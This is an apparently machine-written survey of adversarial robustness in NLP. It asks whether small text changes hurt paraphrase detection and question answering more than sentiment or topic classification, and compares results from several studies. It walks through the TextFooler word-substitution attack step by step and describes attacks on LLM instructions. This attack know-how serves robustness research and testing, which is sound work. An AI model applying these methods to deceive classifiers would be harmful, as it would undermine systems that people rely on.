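# Why adversarial text changes hurt some language tasks more than others

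## The four tasks and the ways of altering their text

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. The subject came to language research from computer vision, where researchers showed in 2013 that noise too faint for a person to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Changes to text are nearly always visible, so work on language relies on changes that are small or that preserve the meaning. These changes do cause errors, and a common claim is that small changes do more damage to paraphrase detection and question answering than to the classification of texts by sentiment or topic.

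### What each task asks for

Sentiment classification labels a single text as positive or negative. SST-2, one of nine tasks in the *GLUE* benchmark of English understanding (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), uses single sentences from film reviews. IMDB uses whole reviews, which averaged 215 words in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). The correct label depends on the reviewer's overall opinion. "The script is thin, but I laughed all the way through" is positive, and replacing "thin" with "flimsy" would not change that.

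Topic classification also takes one text and returns a subject label. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built the AG News dataset from the four largest categories of a corpus of almost half a million news articles, keeping only each article's title and short description. The dataset remains in use, and *ISBC* (2026), which concerns compact codes for text, draws on all 127,600 items. Vocabulary alone is enough to classify most items. For example, the words in a report that a central bank has raised interest rates are enough to place it under Business. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues gave only word counts, with no information about word order, labelled 88.8% of the test items correctly.

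In paraphrase detection, the input is a pair of texts and the output is a yes or no on whether they mean the same thing. QQP consists of question pairs from the website Quora. New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives an example of a duplicate pair, in which "Should I learn Python or Java first?" is matched with a longer question that asks the same thing in other words. Shared words don't reliably show that two questions are duplicates. In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning data, a question about the best technology recruiters around San Diego is paired with one about the best recruiters for technology *executives* there, and the pair is labelled "not duplicate". The software company Explosion wrote in a blog post on the Quora data that no single word can show that two questions are duplicates.

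MRPC, the other paraphrase dataset, pairs sentences from news reports. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, asked two people to judge each pair, with a third to break ties, and the judges agreed 84% of the time. The standard was deliberately loose. Both judges accepted as equivalent two sentences about Charles Prince succeeding a Mr. Weill, although only one describes Prince as Weill's longtime confidant. The correct answer on MRPC therefore depends on both how the two sentences relate and how much difference the judges would overlook.

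Extractive question answering takes a question and a passage and returns a span, an unbroken run of words copied from the passage. In SQuAD, the standard dataset, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", taken from a passage stating that precipitation "falls under gravity". For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) told the question writers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting to enforce this. In a hand-checked sample of 192 questions, 64% differed in sentence structure from the passage sentence that held the answer, and a third used a synonym for a key word in it. A correct answer depends on matching the question to one place in the passage, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible spans.

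| Dataset | Input | Output | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | one sentence from a film review | positive or negative | 67,000 training, 1,800 test |
| IMDB | a whole film review | positive or negative | 25,000 training, 25,000 test |
| AG News | a news title and description | World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology | 120,000 training, 7,600 test |
| QQP | two questions | duplicate or not | 364,000 training, 391,000 test |
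| MRPC | two news sentences | equivalent or not | 3,700 training, 1,700 test |
| SQuAD | a question and a Wikipedia paragraph | a span of the paragraph | 107,785 questions in all |

Researchers usually score the classification tasks by accuracy, the share of correct answers. For QQP and MRPC, whose classes are unequal in size, they also report F1, which balances false alarms against misses. SQuAD's F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted span and the correct one.

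### Four levels of alteration

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a text, chosen or designed to make a model answer wrongly. It always starts from an ordinary input. The wider term "adversarial example", as TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* explains, also covers inputs that someone wrote from scratch to fool a model. (TextAttack is an open-source library of such attacks.)

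*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by the unit of text they change. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, turning "superb" into "supreb", for example, and a spell-checker catches many of these changes. Word-level attacks replace whole words, usually with near-synonyms. Sentence-level attacks add material and can leave every original word in place. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) appended a sentence about an invented quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl" to a passage about the quarterback John Elway. The model's answer changed from "John Elway", which was correct, to the invented player's name.

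Rewording, the fourth level, recasts a sentence while aiming to keep its meaning. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, give the example of changing "How old are you" to "What's your age". Goyal and colleagues class rewording as a sentence-level attack, but it makes different demands on a model than adding a sentence does, because it can replace the original evidence word by word instead of leaving it intact. It is also harder to do without changing the meaning, since, as Jia and Liang observe, most edits to a sentence change what it means.

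### When the correct answer moves too

A model should change its answer only if an edit changes the correct answer. Such an edit is label-changing, while an edit that keeps the correct answer the same is label-preserving. The same edit can be either, depending on the task. For example, replacing "Prague" with "Vienna" in a review of a thriller set in Prague does not change the reviewer's verdict, and a report of a football match in Prague still belongs under Sports after the same edit. But if the word is in one of two sentences that describe the same match, the sentences no longer agree. If it is in a passage paired with the question "Where did the teams play?", the correct answer becomes Vienna.

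Jin and colleagues noticed this in their own results. Changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" would hardly affect sentiment, but the new sentence no longer follows from a premise that mentions only a kid. Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes a hypothetical task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" would do this. In practice, supposedly harmless edits have changed the correct answer often enough to raise doubts about some published results.

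A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when an edit leaves the correct answer the same. It is undersensitive if it keeps its answer when an edit changes the correct answer or removes the basis for it. Niu and Bansal built tests of both kinds for dialogue systems. Their "Should-Not-Change" edits include changing "She bought a bike" to "She purchased a bicycle", and their "Should-Change" edits include changing "I want some coffee" to "I don't want some coffee".

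Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, searched for the second failure in question answering. They used a version of the language model BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage cannot answer, so the model could decline to answer. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", it correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98% confidence. The researchers then altered the question until the passage no longer contained an answer, but the model still answered "San Mateo", with 99% confidence. They counted an attack as successful only if confidence in the original answer rose, which is a stricter test than requiring the answer to stay the same.

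The Elway case shows how both terms can apply to the same error. The added sentence did not change the correct answer, but the model changed its own, so the error is oversensitivity by the definitions here. Jia and Liang call the underlying weakness "overstability" because the model failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. The definitions here describe the observable error instead, which can be counted without a theory of what went wrong inside the model.

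### A word-substitution attack, step by step

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues designed, is the usual model for attacks at the level of words. It needs no access to a classifier's internals, only the ability to submit texts and see the predicted label with its confidence score. Take an invented review, and suppose a classifier gives it a 0.94 probability of being positive:

> The plot is predictable, but the acting is superb and the ending delightful.

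TextFooler starts by ranking the words by influence. It deletes each word in turn, submits what is left, and records the change:

influence of a word = P(positive) for the full review − P(positive) for the review without that word

Suppose the probability drops to 0.71 without "superb", an influence of 0.23, and to 0.78 without "delightful", an influence of 0.16. Removing "predictable" raises it to 0.97, so that word ranks near the bottom. If a deletion had changed the label by itself, the formula would also have added the gain in the new label's score, ranking the word higher. The list excludes function words such as "the" and "but" because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

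TextFooler next looks for synonyms of "superb". It takes the 50 nearest words in a table of word vectors, which are lists of numbers trained so that synonyms lie close together, and discards any with a similarity below 0.7. Suppose "excellent", "terrific", "superbly" and "lavish" remain. A part-of-speech check removes "superbly" because it is an adverb. A separate model then turns the review before and after each swap into vectors and compares them. This check removes "lavish" because it changes the review's vector too much. The classifier then scores the review with each remaining word, giving 0.93 for "excellent" and 0.66 for "terrific". Neither word flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "terrific", which lowers the score more, and moves on to "delightful".

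There, "enchanting" lowers the probability of positive to 0.46 and "ravishing" lowers it to 0.38. Both flip the label, so the selection rule changes. TextFooler now takes whichever successful replacement keeps the review closest to the original, which is "enchanting", and the search stops. The review now praises terrific acting and an enchanting ending, with two of its thirteen words altered, and the classifier labels it negative.

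Much of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. The procedure is also greedy, meaning that it settles each replacement before going to the next and never goes back. A review that survives this search might therefore still be misclassified under some other combination of allowed synonyms.

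Researchers often score such an attack by its attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that it turns into wrong ones. TextAttack gives the example of a run on 200 film reviews. The classifier had 157 right before the attack, and the attack flipped 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 14.5%. The performance drop rate, which is the loss in score divided by the score on the unaltered text, is also 81.5%. The two rates match because the score is accuracy and the attack altered only reviews that the classifier had right. They can differ when the score is F1 or when an alteration also turns some wrong answers into right ones.

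### Altering the instruction instead of the text

A classifier trained for a single task receives only the text it has to judge, while a general-purpose language model also receives an instruction, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative". An attacker can therefore alter the instruction as well as the text. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the merging of task and text into one prompt among the main differences between older and newer research on robustness.

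Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write the input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the text to be judged. An attack on the text looks for a change to one x that makes the model wrong about that x. Their attack on the instruction looks for one change to P that raises the model's total error over a whole dataset, without changing any review, question pair or passage. One altered instruction can therefore cause many wrong answers. The correct answers stay the same as long as the altered instruction still asks for the same thing.

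In Zhu and colleagues' attacks on instructions, whether SST-2 or SQuAD 2.0 lost more depends on which models go into the average. With TextFooler, the average loss was 35% of the score on SST-2 and 25% on SQuAD 2.0, which appears to reverse the usual claim. But two of the six models, Vicuna and Llama 2, have no SQuAD score, and Vicuna lost 83% on SST-2 across all attacks. The four models with both scores all lost more on SQuAD, though sometimes only slightly: 5% against 4% for Flan-T5-large, 10% against 3% for UL2, 22% against 17% for ChatGPT and 27% against 24% for GPT-4. Because the attacks left the reviews and passages intact, these results don't show how the same models would cope with altered ones.

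### The claim to be tested

The hypothesis is that small changes to the input text reduce performance more on paraphrase detection and extractive question answering than on sentiment and topic classification. To isolate the effect of the task, a fair test must use the same model, the same kind of edit and a similar share of altered text, and people must confirm that the correct answers haven't changed. The clearest support would be a larger performance drop on QQP, MRPC and SQuAD than on SST-2, IMDB and AG News under these conditions. The gap would also have to recur with other models and other kinds of edit.

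Equal drops under those conditions, or larger drops for sentiment or topic, would count against the claim. It would also fail as a claim about robustness if the gap disappeared once researchers removed the edits that had changed the correct answer, or if the gap only reflected how hard each task was before the text was altered. Researchers need to count label-changing edits separately, because a model that gave the same answer to every input would never be oversensitive and would score perfectly on every test that used only label-preserving edits.

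## What comparisons across tasks have measured

Several studies have tested adversarial edits on more than one task and reported the damage to each, but their results differ on which task is hurt most. The studies used different models, edits and ways of scoring the damage, and the choice of score alone can reverse a ranking.

### How to score the damage

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on unaltered texts minus the accuracy on altered ones, in percentage points. The performance drop rate divides the drop by the score on unaltered texts. Zhu and colleagues chose the rate for PromptRobust because their 13 datasets use different metrics and have different scores before any alteration, so equal drops in points would not mean equal damage.

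Neither score allows for guessing. On a two-class task with classes of equal size, a coin toss gets 50% right, so a model with 95% accuracy is only 45 points better than a coin. A correction for guessing divides the loss by that margin:

share of margin lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing)

In extractive question answering, a random guess scores almost zero because even a short passage contains thousands of possible spans. Correcting for chance therefore barely changes the result for that task, but it more than doubles the loss on a two-class task.

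| Change in score | Points lost | Share of score lost | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class accuracy, 95 to 75 | 20 | 21% | 44% |
| Question-answering F1, 90 to 75 | 15 | 17% | about 17% |
| Question-answering F1, 90 to 65 | 25 | 28% | about 28% |

If question answering's F1 falls to 75, the two-class task has lost more by every measure. If it falls to 65, question answering has lost more points and a larger share of its score, but the two-class task has still lost a larger share of its margin over guessing. That margin also depends on the number of classes. On AG News, which has four equal classes, a fall from 95 to 75 would remove 29% of the margin.

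The correction works for fixed test sets and random noise, but not for an attack like TextFooler, which keeps trying edits on each item until the model gets it wrong. Such an attack can push accuracy far below chance, and the formula then gives losses above 100%.

Attack success rate avoids the problem by counting only answers that were right before the edit, so it leaves out any wrong answers that the edit repairs. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 items right, and an edit breaks 24 of those answers and repairs 4 of the other 5. Accuracy falls to 75, a performance drop rate of 21%, but the attack success rate is 25%. In question answering, a predicted span can be partly right, so researchers must also decide how to count such answers before they can calculate the rate. Most report F1 instead, so comparisons between sentiment and question answering often set a success rate beside a fall in F1.

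### Challenge sets for 19 fine-tuned models

The best-known evidence for the gap between tasks comes from fixed challenge sets. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 to find the training and test sets that robustness researchers used most. They then fine-tuned 19 models on the training sets, one task at a time. The models ranged from 60 million to 13 billion parameters and included RoBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5. All are now several generations old, so the scores may not reflect how current models perform.

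For each challenge set, Gupta and colleagues considered only models that scored at least 85 on the ordinary test set. They reported the best challenge score among these models and how far it fell below the same model's ordinary score. The figures therefore describe the most favourable case for each set, and those for different sets can come from different models.

| Challenge set | Task | Best score | Drop in points |
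|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IMDB | sentiment | 94.5 | 2.1 |
| IMDB contrast set, edited reviews | sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| PAWS-QQP | paraphrase detection | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| AddSent | question answering | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| AddOneSent | question answering | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| Reworded SQuAD questions, adversarial | question answering | 85.9 | 8.1 |
| Reworded SQuAD questions, ordinary | question answering | 92.6 | 1.4 |

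The tasks rank in the same order whether or not scores are corrected for chance. The best model lost 2% of its score on Counterfactual IMDB, 10% on AddSent and 45% on PAWS-QQP. Correcting for chance raises the Counterfactual IMDB loss to about 5%, still half the loss on AddSent. On PAWS-QQP, the correction leaves almost none of the score, because the best model did about as well as random guessing.

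These sets were built by different procedures and test for different failures. Counterfactual IMDB tests for undersensitivity with reviews rewritten to reverse their verdict, which changes the correct label. AddSent tests for oversensitivity by adding a misleading sentence to a passage without changing the correct answer. PAWS-QQP tests whether models rely on word overlap, using question pairs that share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. Because the type of edit changes along with the task, comparing results across these sets can't separate the effects of the two.

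Results within a single task show how much the type of edit matters. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The best inference models lost 42.5 points on the hardest round of ANLI, a set that people wrote to defeat existing models. They lost 21.1 points on a part of HANS that targets grammatical shortcuts, but scored 6.8 points above their ordinary accuracy on the part that targets word overlap. That range is wider than the gap between sentiment and PAWS-QQP. Question answering results also vary. Ordinary rewordings of SQuAD questions lowered scores by only 1.4 points, a smaller drop than sentiment models had on counterfactual IMDB.

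A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a fair test because it uses contrast sets, which are made in broadly the same way for every dataset. Experts edit existing test items by hand to produce small groups of nearly identical items with different correct answers. Consistency is the share of groups in which a model answers every item correctly. Gupta and colleagues gave Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, an instruction and eight worked examples for each dataset. Its consistency was low on the reading datasets BoolQ, Quoref and DROP, and on every other dataset except IMDB, which tests sentiment. This supports a gap between sentiment and reading comprehension, at least for label-changing edits. However, groups differ in size, and a larger group is harder to get entirely right.

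Models also did poorly at paraphrase detection in another test by the same researchers, though it has no sentiment score for comparison. The test used CheckList, a method for testing basic skills with many small, simple sets of examples. All 19 models scored above 89% on ordinary QQP questions, but each scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 CheckList tests, and there were some tests that every model failed. One of the smaller models, OPT-125M, averaged only 51%.

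In their last experiment, Gupta and colleagues ran five attacks, including TextFooler, on the topic classification dataset AG News and the inference dataset MNLI. They first used the usual attack success rate, then a stricter version that counted an edit only if the correct answer stayed the same and a trained detector failed to flag the text. Under the stricter version, TextFooler's success against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, broke 51.5% fewer MNLI examples but only 20.3% fewer AG News examples. The usual rate had therefore overstated the damage to both tasks, and more so for MNLI, where the model compares two sentences. The figures are rough because the test used 100 examples per task and relied on GPT-4 to judge the correct answers, with an estimated error of 10 to 20%.

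### Altered instructions

PromptRobust at first appears to show the reverse. Zhu and colleagues altered the instructions but not the texts, using seven attacks that ranged from typos to rewording. Averaged across the seven attacks, scores fell by about 12% on SQuAD 2.0, 25% on SST-2, 26% on QQP and 34% on MRPC. Of the 13 datasets, only one, a translation set, had a smaller drop than SQuAD 2.0. Adding "and true is true" or a similar phrase to the end of the instruction lowered scores by 2% on SQuAD 2.0 and 25% on MRPC.

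One plausible reason question answering holds up in this design is that a SQuAD item contains its own question, so a model may still work out what to do when the instruction is damaged. An MRPC item is a pair of sentences with no hint of what to do with them.

But the averages cover different sets of models. Vicuna and Llama 2, the two most fragile models, count towards the classification figures but not towards SQuAD, where their output was meaningless even before any attack. Vicuna's 83% loss on SST-2 means that at most 17% of its answers were still correct, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. It was probably failing to return a usable label much of the time, since merely misreading some reviews would not lower its accuracy that far.

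Across the four models with complete results, performance drops by an average of 16% on SQuAD (question answering), 12% on SST-2 (sentiment), and 12% on MRPC and 11% on QQP (both paraphrase detection). Question answering loses slightly more than the other two tasks, which are about level, but the ranking varies between models.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MRPC | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
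| UL2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Vicuna | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.52 | none |
| Llama 2 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.84 | none |

GPT-4's performance drop rate was high on SQuAD (0.27) and low on MRPC (0.04), although the hypothesis groups these two tasks together. These numbers are weak evidence, though. The researchers tested GPT-4 only on instructions they had designed to mislead ChatGPT, because attacking GPT-4 directly cost too much. The standard deviation on SST-2 was 0.38, larger than the difference between GPT-4's drop rates on any two tasks, and the SQuAD sample had only 200 items.

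The order also depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. With a plain task instruction and no examples, the average loss was 43% on QQP and 31% on SST-2. With three examples added, the average loss on the same questions and reviews was 16% for QQP and 22% for SST-2, so paraphrase detection went from more fragile than sentiment classification to less fragile.

### One attack on sentiment and question answering

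Running the same attack on several tasks isolates the effect of the task better. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019) did this for sentiment analysis and question answering by adding one generated sentence to each text. The sentiment task was to predict the rating of Yelp reviews, from one to five stars, and the questions came from SQuAD.

T3 starts from a seed sentence, which is either taken from the review under attack or made by turning a question into a statement with a false answer. An encoder converts the seed into vectors, following the sentence's grammatical structure. T3 then uses the target model's internals to find the smallest change to the vectors that produces the chosen wrong output, and a decoder converts the changed vectors back into words. The new sentence goes before the review or after the passage. For SQuAD, T3 also rejects any sentence that shares words with the sentence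 containing the correct answer, to avoid contradicting it.

The T3 attack hurt BERT more on sentiment classification than on question answering. BERT's accuracy on reviews was 70.3% before the attack, and the word-level version of T3 made it give the wrong rating to 99.3% of them. On SQuAD, BERT's F1 fell by 63%, from 88.6 to 33.2. When the attack had to produce a specific false answer rather than any false answer, F1 fell only to 47.3.

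The attack might have been easier on the reviews, where it had to change a single label with five possible values, than on SQuAD, where it had to move both the start and the end of the answer. Access to the model's internals also matters. When the sentences were made against a different model, BERT's losses were much smaller, at about 55% on the reviews and 35% on SQuAD, but still larger on the reviews. A sentence-level version of T3, which produces more natural text, narrowed the gap further. BERT kept 36.3% accuracy on the reviews, and the share of SQuAD questions it answered exactly right fell from 81.2% to 49.1%.

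An added sentence can also be real evidence of a review's sentiment, which it isn't for the answer to a question. For example, a line of praise added to a complaint makes the rating less clear. When Wang and colleagues asked people to do both tasks, their accuracy on the reviews fell from 95% to 82%, and their score on the questions fell from 91 to about 83. People also lost slightly more on sentiment, but far too little to explain how much the models lost. T3 is therefore fairly strong evidence that question answering is not always the more fragile task, though it is less informative about edits that replace words inside a text.

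### One attack on sentiment and paraphrase detection

*Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024) reports character-level attacks on four models, using sentiment, paraphrase and inference data in 12 Indian languages. The attack ranks words by their influence on the prediction, much as TextFooler does, then swaps a single character in each word it changes. In the phonetic version, the new character has a similar sound, such as a long vowel for a short one. The table gives average accuracy before and after the phonetic attack. For paraphrase detection, the attack altered only the first sentence of each pair.

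| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Paraphrase accuracy | Points lost, sentiment / paraphrase | Share of score lost, sentiment / paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 93.7 to 27.6 | 56.5 to 15.3 | 66 / 41 | 71% / 73% |
| MuRIL | 85.5 to 18.9 | 60.6 to 36.0 | 67 / 25 | 78% / 41% |
| XLM-R | 81.4 to 23.7 | 56.9 to 11.2 | 58 / 46 | 71% / 80% |
| mBERT | 63.6 to 15.0 | 55.6 to 19.9 | 49 / 36 | 76% / 64% |

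All four models lose more points on sentiment analysis than on paraphrase detection. But the loss on paraphrase detection is a slightly larger share of the original score for IndicBERTv2, and a clearly larger share for XLM-R. The ranking of the two tasks can therefore depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the score.

Neither ranking is very reliable, because the paraphrase models could barely do the task. If the classes are balanced, a model that can solve 13% of the examples and guesses the rest at random will score 56.5%, and about three-quarters of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. An attack easily turns such guesses into wrong answers, which reveals little about the paraphrase task itself. By the same calculation, about 7% of IndicBERTv2's correct sentiment answers were lucky guesses.

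The damage also depends on which sentence is altered. In the inference data, IndicBERTv2 lost 62% of its score when phonetic edits were made to the premise, the sentence that supplies the evidence, and 74% when they were made to the hypothesis, the sentence that may or may not follow. It lost 71% on sentiment, so whether inference counts as more or less fragile than sentiment depends on which sentence the attacker changes. Ghosh and colleagues also asked native speakers of Hindi and Bengali to label altered texts, but only for sentiment. The Bengali speakers' accuracy fell from 91% to 82% on phonetic edits, so some of the altered reviews were hard for people too.

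Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, compared tasks using an attack that makes a model write its own adversarial examples. PromptAttack gives the model a text with its correct label and prompts it to write a new version that keeps the meaning but should receive a different label. Each prompt includes one of nine editing instructions, such as adding a typo, replacing up to two words with synonyms, or rewording the sentence. A filter then discards versions that differ too much from the original, based on the share of words changed and an automatic measure of similarity. The strongest form of the attack tries all nine instructions and succeeds if the model mislabels any of the resulting versions.

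Under that form, attacks succeeded much more often on sentiment classification than on paraphrase detection. When the request included examples of each edit, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 was 75.2% on SST-2 (sentiment) and 39.6% on QQP (paraphrase). SST-2 also had the higher rate for both sizes of Llama 2 tested, at 48.4% against 17.3% for the smaller model and 75.4% against 46.9% for the larger. Xu and colleagues also tried two existing collections of attacked texts, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. Across three models and four attacks, the success rate was higher on SST-2 in 11 of 12 comparisons.

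The results for single edits look quite different. These are the rates for GPT-3.5 without examples in the request:

| Edit | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Add typos to up to two words | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Change up to two letters | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Add up to two characters at the end | 3.9% | 8.5% |
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 4.9% | 6.6% |
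| Add up to two neutral words | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Add a meaningless username | 22.4% | 12.1% |
| Reword the sentence | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Change the sentence structure | 17.6% | 12.5% |

Five of the nine edits, including synonyms and most of the typos, succeeded more often on QQP. The other four succeeded more often on SST-2, with wide margins for added words and usernames. The combined attack succeeds on a text if any one edit does, so the edits that work best on SST-2's reviews largely determine its overall success rate there. A comparison limited to synonyms would have supported the hypothesis, although synonym success rates were very low on both datasets.

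Some of the successes on SST-2 may also be real changes of meaning. The model is told to aim for the opposite label, and the easiest way to do that with a review is to change the opinion it expresses. Adding examples to the request raised the success rate of rewording from 10.4% to 39.2% on SST-2 but only from 11.0% to 11.2% on QQP. The similarity filter used a different threshold for each task, so it may not have been equally strict for both.

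Results were less uniform when *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) tested newer models on AdvGLUE++, a collection of GLUE items with character-level and word-level edits chosen to mislead three open models. The study examined how compression affects a model's reliability, but it also tested uncompressed versions on SST-2, QQP and MNLI, measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

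| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, base version | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| The same, fine-tuned on mathematics | 25.8 | 6.8 | 24.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.2 | 63.9 | 33.9 |

Of 12 versions of Llama 2, five lost more points on QQP than on SST-2, and the other seven lost fewer. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, which is unrelated to either task, reversed the order. All four uncompressed versions of Qwen 2.5 lost about 40 points more on QQP than on SST-2. This was the largest gap in favour of the hypothesis in any comparison that used one collection of attacks.

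Even if the 7B Qwen model had answered every unaltered question pair correctly, a drop of 63.4 points would leave it at 36.6%, well below the roughly 50% that a confused model would get by guessing. Either the edits consistently pushed it towards the wrong answer, or many of them changed the correct one. Asante and colleagues also found drops of almost zero for heavily compressed Qwen models, but drops alone can't show whether those models were robust or had little accuracy left to lose.

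### Comparisons since late 2025

Newer work mostly studies typos and tasks that require several steps of reasoning. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports larger losses on grade-school mathematics in several languages than on classification tasks such as natural language inference. At the highest rate of typos, Qwen models' accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from about 40% to 27%, a relative drop of about a third.

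*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a sharper contrast. Swapping letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score by 13 points on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but left its score stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Frontier models showed the same pattern. A task can therefore require reading a passage without being sensitive to typos, though BoolQ doesn't test extractive question answering, where the answer is a span of the passage. Filler text did little harm on any of the tasks, unlike the sentences in AddSent, which contain a competing answer.

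Differences between models can be as large as those between tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on labelling requests by what the user wants, a task close to topic classification.

That evaluation found that typos lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points and that of a DeepSeek model of similar size by 25.9. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best accuracy on clean text but lost 11.7 points, so a high starting score did not guarantee robustness. The main findings on typos exclude models that scored 30% or less on clean text, since a model that scores near chance can't drop much further.

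Large models are still vulnerable to adversarial text changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lower even the largest models' scores by several points, and that commercial frontier models lose about as much as open ones. *LANTERN* (2026) distinguishes tasks with fixed answer choices from tasks that require free text, a distinction that may matter more for current models than the one between sentiment and paraphrase tasks. Like most of this work, *LANTERN* assumes that its edits preserve meaning.

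### Which designs find the gap

The table groups the main comparisons by their results relative to sentiment classification. It omits topic classification because almost none of these studies included it, and the AG News experiment compared it only with inference.

| Comparison | What changed | Paraphrase detection against sentiment | Question answering against sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, challenge sets | a different kind of edit for each task | gap: 42.2 points lost against 2.1 | gap: 9.7 points lost against 2.1 |
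| Gupta and colleagues, contrast sets | expert edits that change the answer | not tested | gap: low consistency except on IMDB |
| Zhu and colleagues, all available results | the instruction | gap on MRPC, almost none on QQP | reverse, with two fragile models missing |
| Zhu and colleagues, four models with full results | the instruction | no gap | small gap: 16% lost against 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | one added sentence | not tested | reverse |
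| Ghosh and colleagues | single characters within words | reverse in points, split by share of score | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues, nine edits combined | one sentence of the input | reverse | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues, single edits on GPT-3.5 | one sentence of the input | split: gap for five edits, reverse for four | not tested |
| Asante and colleagues, Llama 2 | characters and words | split: gap in five versions of 12 | not tested |
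| Asante and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 | characters and words | gap: 63.4 points lost against 21.9 at 7B | not tested |

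## How many parts of a text can change its label

The comparisons disagree, but the tasks themselves may give a reason to expect paraphrase detection and question answering to be more fragile. A clear film review usually supports its verdict in several places, so changing one phrase rarely reverses it, but two sentences stop being paraphrases as soon as one important detail differs. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, quantified this kind of difference with block sensitivity, which reflects how many separate parts of an input can each change the output. They wanted to explain why some tasks are harder to learn than others, which is a different question from how well a trained model withstands an attack.

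### Counting the changes that flip an answer

The measure comes from the mathematics of Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return one of two answers. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is a count:

s(f, x) = the number of positions in x where flipping that one bit changes f(x)

Parity, the function that returns whether a string of bits has an even number of ones, has the highest possible sensitivity. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so every string of n bits has sensitivity n. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1 on every string.

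Two toy functions come closer to the language tasks. In one, the majority of five yes-or-no cues determines the answer, much as the opinions in a review add up to a verdict. If at least four cues agree, no single change flips the answer. If they split three to two, changing any of the three majority cues flips it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a majority function has non-zero sensitivity only where the inputs are nearly balanced.

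The other function compares two lists of three binary slots and returns "match" only if they agree in every slot. The lists could stand for two sentences that each report who did something, where and when. If the lists match, changing any of the six entries breaks the match. If they differ in one slot, changing either entry in that slot makes them match. If they differ in two slots, no single change can make them match.

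Block sensitivity also allows changes to several positions at once. For a string of bits, it is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of positions such that flipping all the bits in any one group changes the answer.

| Input | Single changes that flip the answer | Separate groups that each flip it |
|---|---|---|
| Five cues, all agree | 0 | 1 |
| Five cues, four against one | 0 | 2 |
| Five cues, three against two | 3 | 3 |
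| Two lists, all three slots match | 6 | 6 |
| Two lists, one slot differs | 2 | 2 |
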